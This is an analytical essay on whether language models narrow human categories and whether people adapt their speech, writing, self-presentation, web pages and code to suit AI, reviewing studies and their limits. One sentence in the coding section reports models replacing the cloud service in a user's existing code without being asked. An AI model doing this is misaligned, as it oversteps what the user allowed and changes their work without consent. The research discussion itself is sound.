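Reward models can also narrow the range of good answers an assistant gives. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. The reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well when the raters disagreed. They also matched less well among answers that people rated about equally, although some of that drop is unavoidable because there is less difference to predict. An assistant trained on such scores may learn to favour one of several answers that people consider equally good.

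Some categories come from written policies. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and the developer then trains it on the revisions. A principle such as "harmlessness" is a category, and somebody has to decide what falls under it.

Product designers add more categories when they build forms, menus and other software around a model. Haghighi and colleagues examined Generative Agents, a simulated world in which a language model runs 25 characters. The designers chose to rank the events in each character's memory by relevance, recency and importance, and the language model scores the importance of each event. Eating breakfast alone gets a low score and a romantic break-up a high one. The memory leaves out dreams and visions, which matter a great deal in some cultures.

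### What chatbots assume when nobody asks

Haghighi and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Washington also ran an early test of what chatbots assume to exist. They put 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard. When they asked what a human is, some chatbots gave separate biological, cultural and philosophical definitions, but all of them started from the individual organism. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western ideas. The chatbots usually named specific Western philosophies, such as humanism and rationalism, but often grouped others under broad headings such as "Indigenous ontologies". However, Bard and GPT-4 both mentioned Asase Yaa, the earth mother of Akan cosmology.

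Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025) gives a simpler example. Haghighi asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree and got a trunk and branches without roots. When she said she was from Iran, ChatGPT added stereotypical Iranian patterns and a desert, but still no roots. Roots appeared only when she wrote that everything in the world is connected.

The researchers asked each chatbot each question only once, and they describe the exercise as a kind of thought experiment, not an audit. All four systems are now out of date. The researchers also didn't put the questions to people for comparison, and plenty of people would leave out the roots if asked to draw a tree. The study is fair evidence that the chatbots had default assumptions and had information about alternatives that they did not offer, but it cannot show whether those defaults differed from their users' own.

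### Does post-training move models away from people?

A much larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), does compare models with people. The researchers assembled records of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. In one task, people decided whether "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to participants' actual choices, and compared base models with their post-trained versions.

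The post-trained versions did worse in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason and 0.07 for those trained to handle images. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. But in at least one family of models, the gap from instruction training is growing. It rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

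For the first link, the study is indirect evidence that assistants move away from ordinary human behaviour during post-training, when developers shape them most. It measures how well models predict people's choices, which is different from whether they share people's categories. Reasoning training teaches models to give correct answers, so a model may predict people worse simply because it no longer makes their mistakes. Post-training also does not have to make predictions worse. Centaur, which researchers trained on earlier experiments of this kind, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks.

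### How similar are different models' answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* suggests that models' odd categories would not cancel out across a population that used many models, though they might partly do so if each model had its own. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used software to score how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers.

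When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

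Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a score of 0.8 is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because any two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone. When the researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical score was still 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

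The critics also disputed the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two main groups, which described time as a river or as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues checked answers from 43 of the original models and found a river in 90.2 per cent of them and weaving in 3.3 per cent. This corrects the description but does not make the answers look more varied. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics the critics tested on newer models.

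Neither team compared its results with human answers, and people have likened time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and left them out. Comparing models with people would best test the first link, but AI-written submissions are making that harder.

### The case that there is little to impose

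One argument against the first link is that the world determines which categories are useful. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, sets out a version of this argument in three claims: for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away; people's everyday concepts are these summaries; and many different kinds of learner will find the same ones. For example, anyone who wants to predict how a tank of gas will affect its surroundings needs to know the gas's temperature, not the position of every molecule.

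Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a result about when one learner's concepts must be translatable into another's. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two things, X₁ and X₂, which could be two separate portions of a gas. Each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, but they may choose different ones. Alice's variable Λ (lambda) is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

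P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition means that once Alice knows Λ, learning about one portion tells her nothing more about the other. The second means that she can work out Λ from either portion alone. Temperature comes close to meeting both. Bob's variable must account for everything that connects the two portions, and temperature is part of what connects them, so anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out the temperature. Alice's concept can therefore be translated whatever variable Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only natural latents are guaranteed to be translatable in this way, and showed that both results hold approximately when the conditions do.

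A recruiter's idea of "leadership potential" is a harder case. It meets the theorem's conditions only if the same leadership potential can be read from a CV alone and from an interview alone, and nothing else connects the two. But an applicant's schooling, for example, affects both. A model and a recruiter might still arrive at the same idea of leadership potential, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

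There is also some evidence that trained models converge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as models improve, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 image models, the more capable ones had more similar representations, and better language models also resembled image models more closely. The researchers compared two models by taking an item, listing the items each model placed nearest to it, and calculating the share that appeared on both lists. The overlap between language and image models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether that is a lot.

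Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when the models have nothing in common. They shuffled the items to find what scores would arise by chance, then corrected for those scores. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still agreed about which items were near one another. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what is converging, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) calls the notion of convergence underspecified.

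Even full agreement about neighbours would not rule out different categories, because a category needs a boundary and the nearest-neighbour test does not measure boundaries. Two doctors, for example, can agree that long-lasting grief resembles depression but disagree about whether it is an illness.

The other argument against the first link is that a language model can use whatever scheme its user asks for. A nurse can tell it to sort notes under her ward's own headings. Requests do have some effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to choose an unusual approach, the share of answers with the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, leaving aside answers that were hard to classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Binz and colleagues found that giving models facts about a participant, such as age, nationality and education,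 hardly improved their predictions of that person's choices. A model can apply headings that someone spells out, but it may not be able to infer how a person sorts things from a short description of that person.

### Categories that people made

Wentworth's hypothesis is most convincing for physical things. A reader's comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that "trees" is more likely to be a natural concept than "justice", because ideas of justice also depend on human instincts and history. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a pawn in chess. Advanced machines will probably recognise dogs by much the same features as we do, but nobody would think of calling a piece of wood a pawn unless they wanted to play the game.

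The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to have deeply alien concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth puts the chance that this view is basically correct at about 10 to 20 per cent. A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky narrowed the disagreement, saying he expects AI to have something like our concept of an electron, but perhaps not our concept of "easy to understand", which depends on the mind doing the understanding. Another commenter listed "marriage" among the concepts that do not depend on the observer. Someone objected that after a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while others would say they had.

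Today's language models were trained on a great deal of text about chess and marriage, so they are unlikely to lack these concepts. That text probably included both the priest's definition of marriage and the divorce lawyer's. The first link depends on which definition the models use when nobody specifies one. The evidence from the chatbots matters more here than the theorem, because the chatbots could give the alternatives but mostly did so only when asked.

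Many users probably never ask a chatbot to use different categories. Someone who has only thought of a human as an individual organism won't ask for another definition, and someone who knows of one may be in too much of a hurry to ask. None of these studies counted how often people override a chatbot's default categories. The nearest evidence is a web search experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, in which people chose the top result partly because it was at the top.

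Widespread use can also make a category more natural. The same reader comments that if influential agents use an otherwise unnatural concept, it becomes useful for predicting events far away, and someone who seems to be Wentworth agrees in a reply. Suppose that hiring software scores "leadership potential", and applicants learn to display it in their CVs and rehearse it for interviews. Employers could then infer it from either the CV or the interview, so the category would come closer to meeting Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. It would also be useful for later models to learn. If people and models eventually agree on a social category, we won't be able to tell from their agreement whether the category was natural from the start or became so because everyone used it.

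### When everyone relies on one model

A slight difference between a model's categories and people's matters more if many institutions use the same model. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that such a monoculture can make decisions worse overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than any one decision-maker.

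They considered two firms hiring in turn from the same pool of applicants. If the second firm uses its own judgement, it assesses the remaining applicants afresh, but if it uses the same algorithm's ranking as the first firm, it takes the next name on the list, even if a mistake put it there. Each firm may do better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two may make better hires overall if neither adopts it.

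Applicants can lose out too. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then one good applicant in a thousand is rejected by all three. If the employers switch to the same model, and it makes half as many mistakes, the figure rises to one in twenty.

Categories can work in the same way as the errors in this example. An applicant whose strengths fit none of a model's categories will face the same categories at every employer that uses it. Employers may not avoid this by buying from different companies, since the models in Pagan and colleagues' hiring audit hardly differed. The answers that Jiang and colleagues collected suggest a less complete monoculture. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers and counted how many of the 25 models had produced them. All 50 would come from one model if the models were completely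 distinct and, by Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate, from about 22 if they were indistinguishable. The actual average was about eight.

### Influence in the other direction

Users also impose categories on models, which the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit calls "ontological entrainment". A chatbot's replies depend partly on what the user seems to expect, including what the user thinks a chatbot is. Someone who expects an individual with its own goals will tend to find one, while someone who expects replies that merely vary with the context will find those. Both will take the replies as confirmation. Developers then train later models on text that contains traces of these assumptions, and those models may reproduce them more readily.

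Kulveit argues this without giving measurements. The argument complicates the first link, because some of what looks like a model's own category scheme may be an assumption that earlier users brought to it. If Kulveit is right, people new to a field are probably the most exposed. An experienced nurse who describes a patient in her profession's terms will probably get an answer in those terms, whereas a student who doesn't yet know them is more likely to get the model's default.

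## Have people begun to change how they speak and work to suit AI?

People have begun to use some of the words that chatbots favour, and some people present themselves differently when they think a machine will judge them. There is much less evidence that people have adopted a model's ideas. Liapis and Panagopoulos arrange the evidence on language as a ladder with four rungs. Changes on the higher rungs would reveal more about how people think, but researchers have found less evidence of them.

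| Rung | What might change | Evidence so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | How often people use particular words | Substantial for academic, institutional and spoken English | Usage changes just as much where few people use AI |
| Phrasing and format | Stock phrases, templates, the usual order of points in a type of document | Emerging | The similarity disappears when people write without help |
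| Framing | The stances people take and the kinds of argument they use | Experiments, mostly within one session | The effect fades after the session |
| Concepts | Definitions, distinctions and the conclusions people draw from them | None yet | Distinctions stay the same although words have changed |

The worry about categories concerns the highest level of change, a change in meaning. Liapis and Panagopoulos accept that a shift in how often people use a word is not a change in what it means. They value such shifts as evidence that material from a model can spread among people and persist.

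The ladder covers only language. Hiring or programming could change without any change in vocabulary, so practices need separate evidence. Why people change also matters. They may copy a chatbot without noticing, accept its suggestion for convenience, or adapt because they expect a reward. A publisher who rewrites web pages to attract visitors will probably stop if the visitors don't come, but someone who copies a chatbot unknowingly has no reason to stop.

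### Words in writing and in speech

The change is easiest to see in academic writing. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that the use of words associated with language models had often grown by more than 3,000 per cent in science and engineering. The words also began to appear together in the same papers. The correlation between "underscore" and "delve" rose from almost none (0.02) in 2022 to 0.31 in 2024.

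This doesn't show that the researchers themselves had changed, because a model may have put both words into the paper. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Speech is better evidence. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 presentations from machine-learning conferences, and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both abstracts and talks. But conference speakers often prepare their talks, perhaps with a chatbot's help.

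Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for ChatGPT's influence on unscripted speech. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) first reported that words ChatGPT uses more than human writers do were spreading in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. For a larger version of the study in 2026, the researchers collected about 1.4 million podcast episodes and kept those in which at least two people took turns to speak. They then used software to select the episodes that sounded spontaneous, which left 824,634. They had trained the software on recordings that people had rated for hesitations, repetitions and similar signs. To identify ChatGPT's characteristic words, they had OpenAI's models polish texts by human writers and compared the words before and after. "Delve" came at or near the top of the list.

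The researchers also needed to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words whose combined frequency had followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They chose words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and left out close synonyms of "delve". If the frequency of "delve" tracked that of the mixture for years and then diverged from it, something probably affected "delve" in particular.

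Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than the synthetic control predicted. The increase was 31 per cent for business podcasts and 32 per cent for education, although the education result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The increase was only 9 per cent in a sample covering all subjects, and sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Yakura and colleagues dropped religious podcasts from the new version because few of them contained real conversation. The differences between subjects are what one would expect if people who encountered ChatGPT's writing more often copied it more, but the researchers did not measure who had used ChatGPT.

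The rise extends beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly so. The other eight became less common, two of them clearly. To test whether ChatGPT had picked up words that were already coming into fashion, the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no such rise. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a second analysis, of 22 million words of unscripted podcast speech, that supports the same conclusion.

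### Copying a chatbot without noticing

Yakura and colleagues also tested directly whether people copy a chatbot's words. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the other word 17 per cent of the time. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures for an imagined human partner. They still used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

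People copy each other's words too, and Yakura and colleagues say the effect was about as large as in studies of human conversation, but one chatbot can talk to millions of people. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also cites evidence that people align their vocabulary more closely with a partner they believe is a computer.

Three minutes is a short delay, and not every conversation has this effect. *Mind the Style* (2026) studied people who used a chatbot for a navigation task. On measures such as message length and overall style, users did not clearly move towards the chatbot's way of writing, although a few features of their language did converge. The experiment with synonyms may have produced a stronger effect because the game required players to name the same kinds of object repeatedly.

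These studies support the second link of the argument, in which people conform to a model out of habit or for a reason. Here the cause is copying, since nobody gained anything by saying "delve". The studies also give some support to the third link, because recordings of human speech now contain some of ChatGPT's word preferences. Yakura and colleagues conclude that developers can no longer treat human language as an independent check on what models produce. That warning is fair for vocabulary, but someone who has switched from "cup" to "mug" may still group the same objects together.

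### What happened when people noticed "delve"

The rise of "delve" did not last. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million scientific papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several similar words began to decline in April 2024, soon after researchers had publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant" kept rising. Geng and Trotta had pointed it out earlier too, but their paper attracted far less attention, and the word is so common that readers rarely find it suspicious. "Is" and "are", which ChatGPT tends to avoid, continued to decline.

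Geng and Trotta infer that researchers kept using language models but removed the words that would reveal it. Another team suggested that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, caused the decline in these words. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline started before the model's release, so the model could not have caused it. The timing supports their argument but does not rule out that GPT-4o contributed later.

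In podcasts, the use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the level that the synthetic control predicted. In the last six months of data, to April 2026, it was 15 per cent below that level in science and technology and 35 per cent below in the sample covering all subjects. It seems more likely that people avoided "delve" because they had learned to associate it with AI than that they were copying OpenAI's later models, which use the word less than people do. Yakura and colleagues found no such decline in speech for other words that ChatGPT avoids.

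The published lists of telltale words gave writers a reason to drop those words, so the lists became worse guides to who had used a model. This is evidence against the fourth link, that going back is hard, at least for a change that people can recognise. Less conspicuous words have lasted longer. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common in podcasts after "delve" had declined.

The use of "delve" has fallen, but if people now say it less than they would have without ChatGPT, the chatbot is still influencing their speech. Yakura and colleagues worry about people who still use such words. Language models help non-native speakers write formal English, but listeners may start to take the resulting vocabulary as a sign of low skill or careless use of AI.

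### Indian writers and American suggestions

The second rung of the ladder is people's phrasing and ways of describing things becoming more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short texts in English: one about their favourite food, one about a celebrity or public figure, one about a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing Tab.

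The model's default suggestions were Western. The most common included pizza and sushi for favourite food, and Christmas for festivals. When a writer had already mentioned something Indian, the model could make further Indian suggestions. Similarly, the chatbots that Haghighi and colleagues questioned could produce alternatives but did not offer them first.

Agarwal and colleagues found that Indian participants who had AI suggestions wrote more like Americans. Some of the change was in what they wrote about, but they also tended to describe their own food and festivals as an outsider might. Across both countries, participants accepted only about one suggestion in eight, but each could supply up to ten words, so accepted text made up 53 per cent of the average Indian text and 42 per cent of the average American one.

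Convenience is the most likely explanation. Suggestions cut the average time Indian participants took to finish a text from 278 seconds to 180, and the average for Americans from 232 to 161. Agarwal and colleagues argue that each suggestion helped Indians less and that they had to edit more, but the evidence on editing is weak. Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5 per cent of tasks and Americans in 59.4 per cent, a gap that could easily arise by chance with so few texts. The researchers report it as highly significant only because their test treated 100 resamplings of the same texts as independent evidence.

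The experiment supports the first link, because the model's defaults differed from what many Indian users would have written, and the second, because users accepted them. It doesn't show that the writers themselves changed. Much of the text came directly from GPT-4o, so some of the similarity between writers was similarity between the model's suggestions. A better test would be to have the same people describe Diwali a month later without suggestions. Fortune (2025) reports a study that came slightly closer. After people had seen Facebook Marketplace listings written by ChatGPT, the average length of their own listings rose from 33 characters to 87. But longer listings are only a small change in style, and could simply be more informative.

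### Essays that stop taking sides

Language models can also change the position a text takes, which belongs on the third rung. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. About half of those 55 used it extensively to write the essay, while the rest looked things up, asked for advice or did not use it to write at all.

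The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9 per cent higher among extensive users than among people without a chatbot. This increase is relative, so if a fifth of unaided writers had stayed neutral, for example, about a third of extensive users would have. Extensive users also said that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as the unaided writers were with theirs.

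Participants were randomly assigned access to the chatbot but chose how much to use it, so the results do not establish that using it removed people's opinions from their essays. People with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let a machine write for them, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Those who used the chatbot only lightly wrote essays similar to those of people without access, so access alone did not have much effect.

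A second part of the study avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars and revised them after an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three small commercial models the same first drafts and comments, then compared their revisions with the students'. Software placed each essay on a map, with essays of similar meaning close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly the same way, into an area where none of the students' essays lay.

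The models did this even when instructed to correct only the grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer follows. The models also replaced personal experience with statistics and general arguments. When instructed to make minimal edits, they still removed between 31 and 56 per cent of the pronouns. The students had hardly changed how many they used.

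This is good evidence for the first link, since the models' standard for a better essay clearly differed from the students'. Newer models may be better at making only small changes when instructed to. The evidence for the second link is weaker, because the students never saw the models' revisions and so could not reject them. We also don't know whether people who submit a neutral essay become more neutral about the question.

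### Peer reviews with different criteria

Reviewing scientific papers is a practice with shared standards and real consequences. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference. A commercial detector had classified 21 per cent of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated, although the conference prohibited this. The researchers selected 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one by a language model, so that both kinds of review covered the same work.

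Human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely than the models to mention a lack of clarity as a weakness, and 32 per cent more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. The models were more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results, and 84 per cent more likely to discuss whether a method would work at a larger scale. They also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, but its detailed results show only 0.3.

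This is some of the clearest evidence for the first link, because it compares people and models on the same task in actual use. Its technical weaknesses are that the detector may have misclassified some reviews and that the researchers used another language model to sort the comments into topics. It is also unclear whether the human criteria are better, since a field in which many results cannot be reproduced might benefit from reviewers who ask about reproducibility more often.

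Abdulhai and colleagues go further and say that language models have begun to change the criteria researchers use. Their figures show that the mix of reviews authors receive has changed, which could affect which papers get accepted. They do not show that human reviewers now care less about clarity. Testing that would require comparing reviews people wrote unaided before and after AI reviews became common. Researchers could also check whether authors have begun to add sections on reproducibility and scale to satisfy AI reviewers. If they have, papers will come to fit the models' criteria, as the third link requires. Reviewers presumably used the models for convenience, whereas authors would be adapting their papers to get better reviews.

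### Presenting oneself to a machine

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think AI will assess them. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and were told that either an AI or a person would judge how they approached a task. On a scale from 1 to 7, those facing the AI rated their approach as more analytical, averaging 6.00 against 5.59 for those facing a person. The gap was 0.44 times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers varied (d = 0.44). By convention, this effect is between small and medium.

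A field pilot produced a smaller effect. The researchers advertised two otherwise identical event planner jobs on the freelancing website Upwork, and said that an AI would assess applications for one and a human would assess applications for the other. The 278 applicants rated themselves on a scale from intuitive (1) to analytical (7). The average was 4.41 among applicants for the AI-assessed job and 4.02 among applicants for the human-assessed job, an effect size of 0.25. The researchers could not guarantee that applicants were split between the jobs at random, and applicants could tell from the question which trait was at issue.

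Later studies dealt with some of these weaknesses. In one, 1,789 people ranked eight descriptions of themselves, four analytical and four intuitive, to qualify for a real pool of research participants. They ranked the analytical ones higher when they expected an algorithm to assess them. Another study included a group who described themselves without being assessed. Their average score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people assessed by a human and 5.85 for people assessed by an AI. Applicants therefore adjust their answers for human assessors too, but more for an AI.

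Goergen and colleagues found that people presented themselves as less intuitive to AI than to a human, and traced this difference to a belief that AI values analysis over emotion and intuition. When the researchers asked people to consider why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the difference disappeared. When they asked for a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the difference reversed, and people presented themselves as more intuitive to AI than to a human.

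So people were adapting to what they imagined AI would reward, which may have nothing to do with what a particular system rewards. For instance, the models that Pagan and colleagues audited responded partly to writing style, which is not the same as having an analytical mind. The second link in the chain of four can therefore hold even when the first does not, because people can conform to a category that the model never had.

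If people change how they present themselves to suit an AI, that behaviour could end up in its training data. Suppose an employer trains its next hiring model on applications from people who all stressed their analytical side. The applicants would look unusually analytical, and the employer might conclude that good candidates are like this. But if everyone exaggerates to the same degree, the trait will no longer distinguish good applicants from bad ones. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general problem for AI systems that exploit patterns in past behaviour, because people adapt and the patterns become obsolete. Even if the trait stopped being useful to the employer, the applications would have become more uniform.

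These results do not suggest lock-in. A short writing exercise was enough to remove the effect, and the same people gave different answers a few days later when the assessor changed. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The studies measured how people described themselves, so they cannot show whether anyone became more analytical at work. The evidence that applicants outside the experiments adapt much is weak. In a survey of 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test, those who suspected more involvement by an algorithm reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

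Other research has found applicants adding keywords to their CVs and interview answers to suit a machine. Trivedi and colleagues expect recruiters to change their criteria in response, and human resources departments to revise their procedures. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it. Researchers could measure it by comparing CVs for similar jobs at employers that adopted AI screening at different times. CVs sent to small firms that read every application by hand would help to show whether applicants were changing their CVs only to pass the screening.

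### Building surroundings that suit the machine

Organisations can also rearrange the work itself. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "enveloping", a term from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space in which it can operate. His standard example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a box in which a simple machine could do the job, rather than a robot that stands at the sink and washes up as a person does, and people learned to load plates into racks. Floridi worries that people may keep adapting their surroundings to machines because that is the easiest way to make the machines work.

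Enveloping can be worth the effort, as it is for most people who own dishwashers. A machine only has to work better when things are arranged in a certain way; it does not need to be intelligent or have a view of the world. Enveloping therefore supports the second link through convenience. Its effect on people's categories depends on what they have to rearrange. Stacking plates to suit a dishwasher does not change what anyone thinks a plate is, but a school that rewrote its subjects as short questions so that software could mark them might end up teaching something different.

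Publishers have long written web pages to suit search engines, so the web is an obvious place to look for enveloping. *SlopShape* (2026) describes a successor to that practice, generative engine optimisation, which means editing web pages so that AI search engines will use them. These engines answer a question in their own words and cite a few pages. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a fast-growing industry now advises publishers on getting their pages cited, usually by adding FAQs, summary boxes, author information and data in a standard machine-readable format.

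Much of the advice to publishers on earning AI citations seems to be wrong. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that engines cite a page more often when its title and paragraphs match the questions people ask. Pages with the recommended additions appear to earn more citations only when compared with pages on other websites, perhaps because well-run sites both add such features and earn more citations. Like the applicants, some publishers are adapting to a mistaken idea of how the AI works. Answering the reader's question clearly does work, and it may also help human readers.

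*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoGEO, a system that automatically rewrites web pages to suit AI search engines. It prompts language models to explain which pages they prefer, extracts general rules from the explanations and rewrites pages to follow them. Because the rules are written down, any publisher can follow or dispute them. In tests, the rewritten pages became more prominent in the engines' answers without making those answers less useful.

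Publishers adapt their pages to AI search to gain visitors and customers, but how much they gain is uncertain. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which only 1 per cent of users who saw an AI summary clicked on a source it cited, while 15 per cent of those who saw no summary clicked on an ordinary result. It also cites an analysis which found that visitors from AI search were 23 times as likely to buy something or take another action the publisher wanted. If the 1 per cent figure is typical and the 23-fold figure is not, many publishers may decide that the effort is not worth it.

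The web could also come to suit AI without any effort by publishers. *SlopShape* cites an industry estimate that AI is the main writer of about half of new English-language articles on the web. A page written by one model may fit another model's preferences simply because the two have similar habits. This could produce the confirming data that the third link requires even if no human had changed how they write. None of these studies measured how many publishers had reorganised their pages for AI, or whether readers had begun to expect the new format.

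### Choosing code that the model knows

Programmers have a stronger reason to adapt, because many now work with AI all day. Most software depends on libraries of ready-made code, and several libraries often do the same job. A model will probably be more reliable with a library that appears thousands of times in its training data than with one that rarely appears there.

*Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) tested six language models and found that they can differ greatly in how well they use libraries with similar functions. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites research in which models tended to choose widely used libraries over less popular ones that would have worked equally well. In another study it cites, models favoured particular cloud-computing companies and sometimes replaced the service in a user's existing code without being asked.

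These preferences could reinforce themselves. If a model handles a popular library well, more programmers will use that library and publish code that depends on it. The next model will learn from this code and handle the library even better, while a newer and perhaps better rival will have too few examples for the model to learn from. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) describes this possibility and names it after the biblical saying that the rich get richer. In terms of the four links, the model's preference differs from what some programmers would choose, they conform because it is convenient, and the code they publish makes the preference look justified.

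So far, the studies show that models favour some libraries and handle some better than others, but not how many programmers have switched libraries as a result. Programmers also favoured popular libraries long before they had AI, for good reasons such as better documentation and more people to ask for help. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare similar libraries, some of which models use better than others, and see whether the gap in their popularity grew after programmers adopted AI tools.

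*Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* advises developers to consider how well AI can use a technology before they choose it. It also warns that low AI proficiency can drive users away from a library, concentrate the market and reduce diversity. The advice makes sense for each team, but if every team follows it, they may cause that concentration. A programmer who lets an AI agent choose the library may also contribute to it, even if her own preferences haven't changed.

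### Medical notes and the consultations behind them

AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, could also lead doctors to rearrange how they work. A scribe that works from sound misses anything left unsaid, so a doctor who notices a swollen ankle has a reason to mention it aloud. Doctors might also start to go through consultations in the order of the note's headings. Patients could benefit from hearing more of the doctor's reasoning, but they might find it harder to raise a problem that fits none of the headings.

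Researchers could not tell from the notes alone whether AI scribes had changed how people speak in consultations. If notes became more uniform after a hospital introduced scribes, the consultations might have changed, or the software might be fitting the same conversations into a standard form. In the second case, it would be doing the work of the medical coders whom Bowker and Star studied. To tell the two apart, researchers would need recordings of consultations from before and after the hospital introduced scribes, and ideally some from days when the scribe was switched off.

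## When would the loop become hard to escape?

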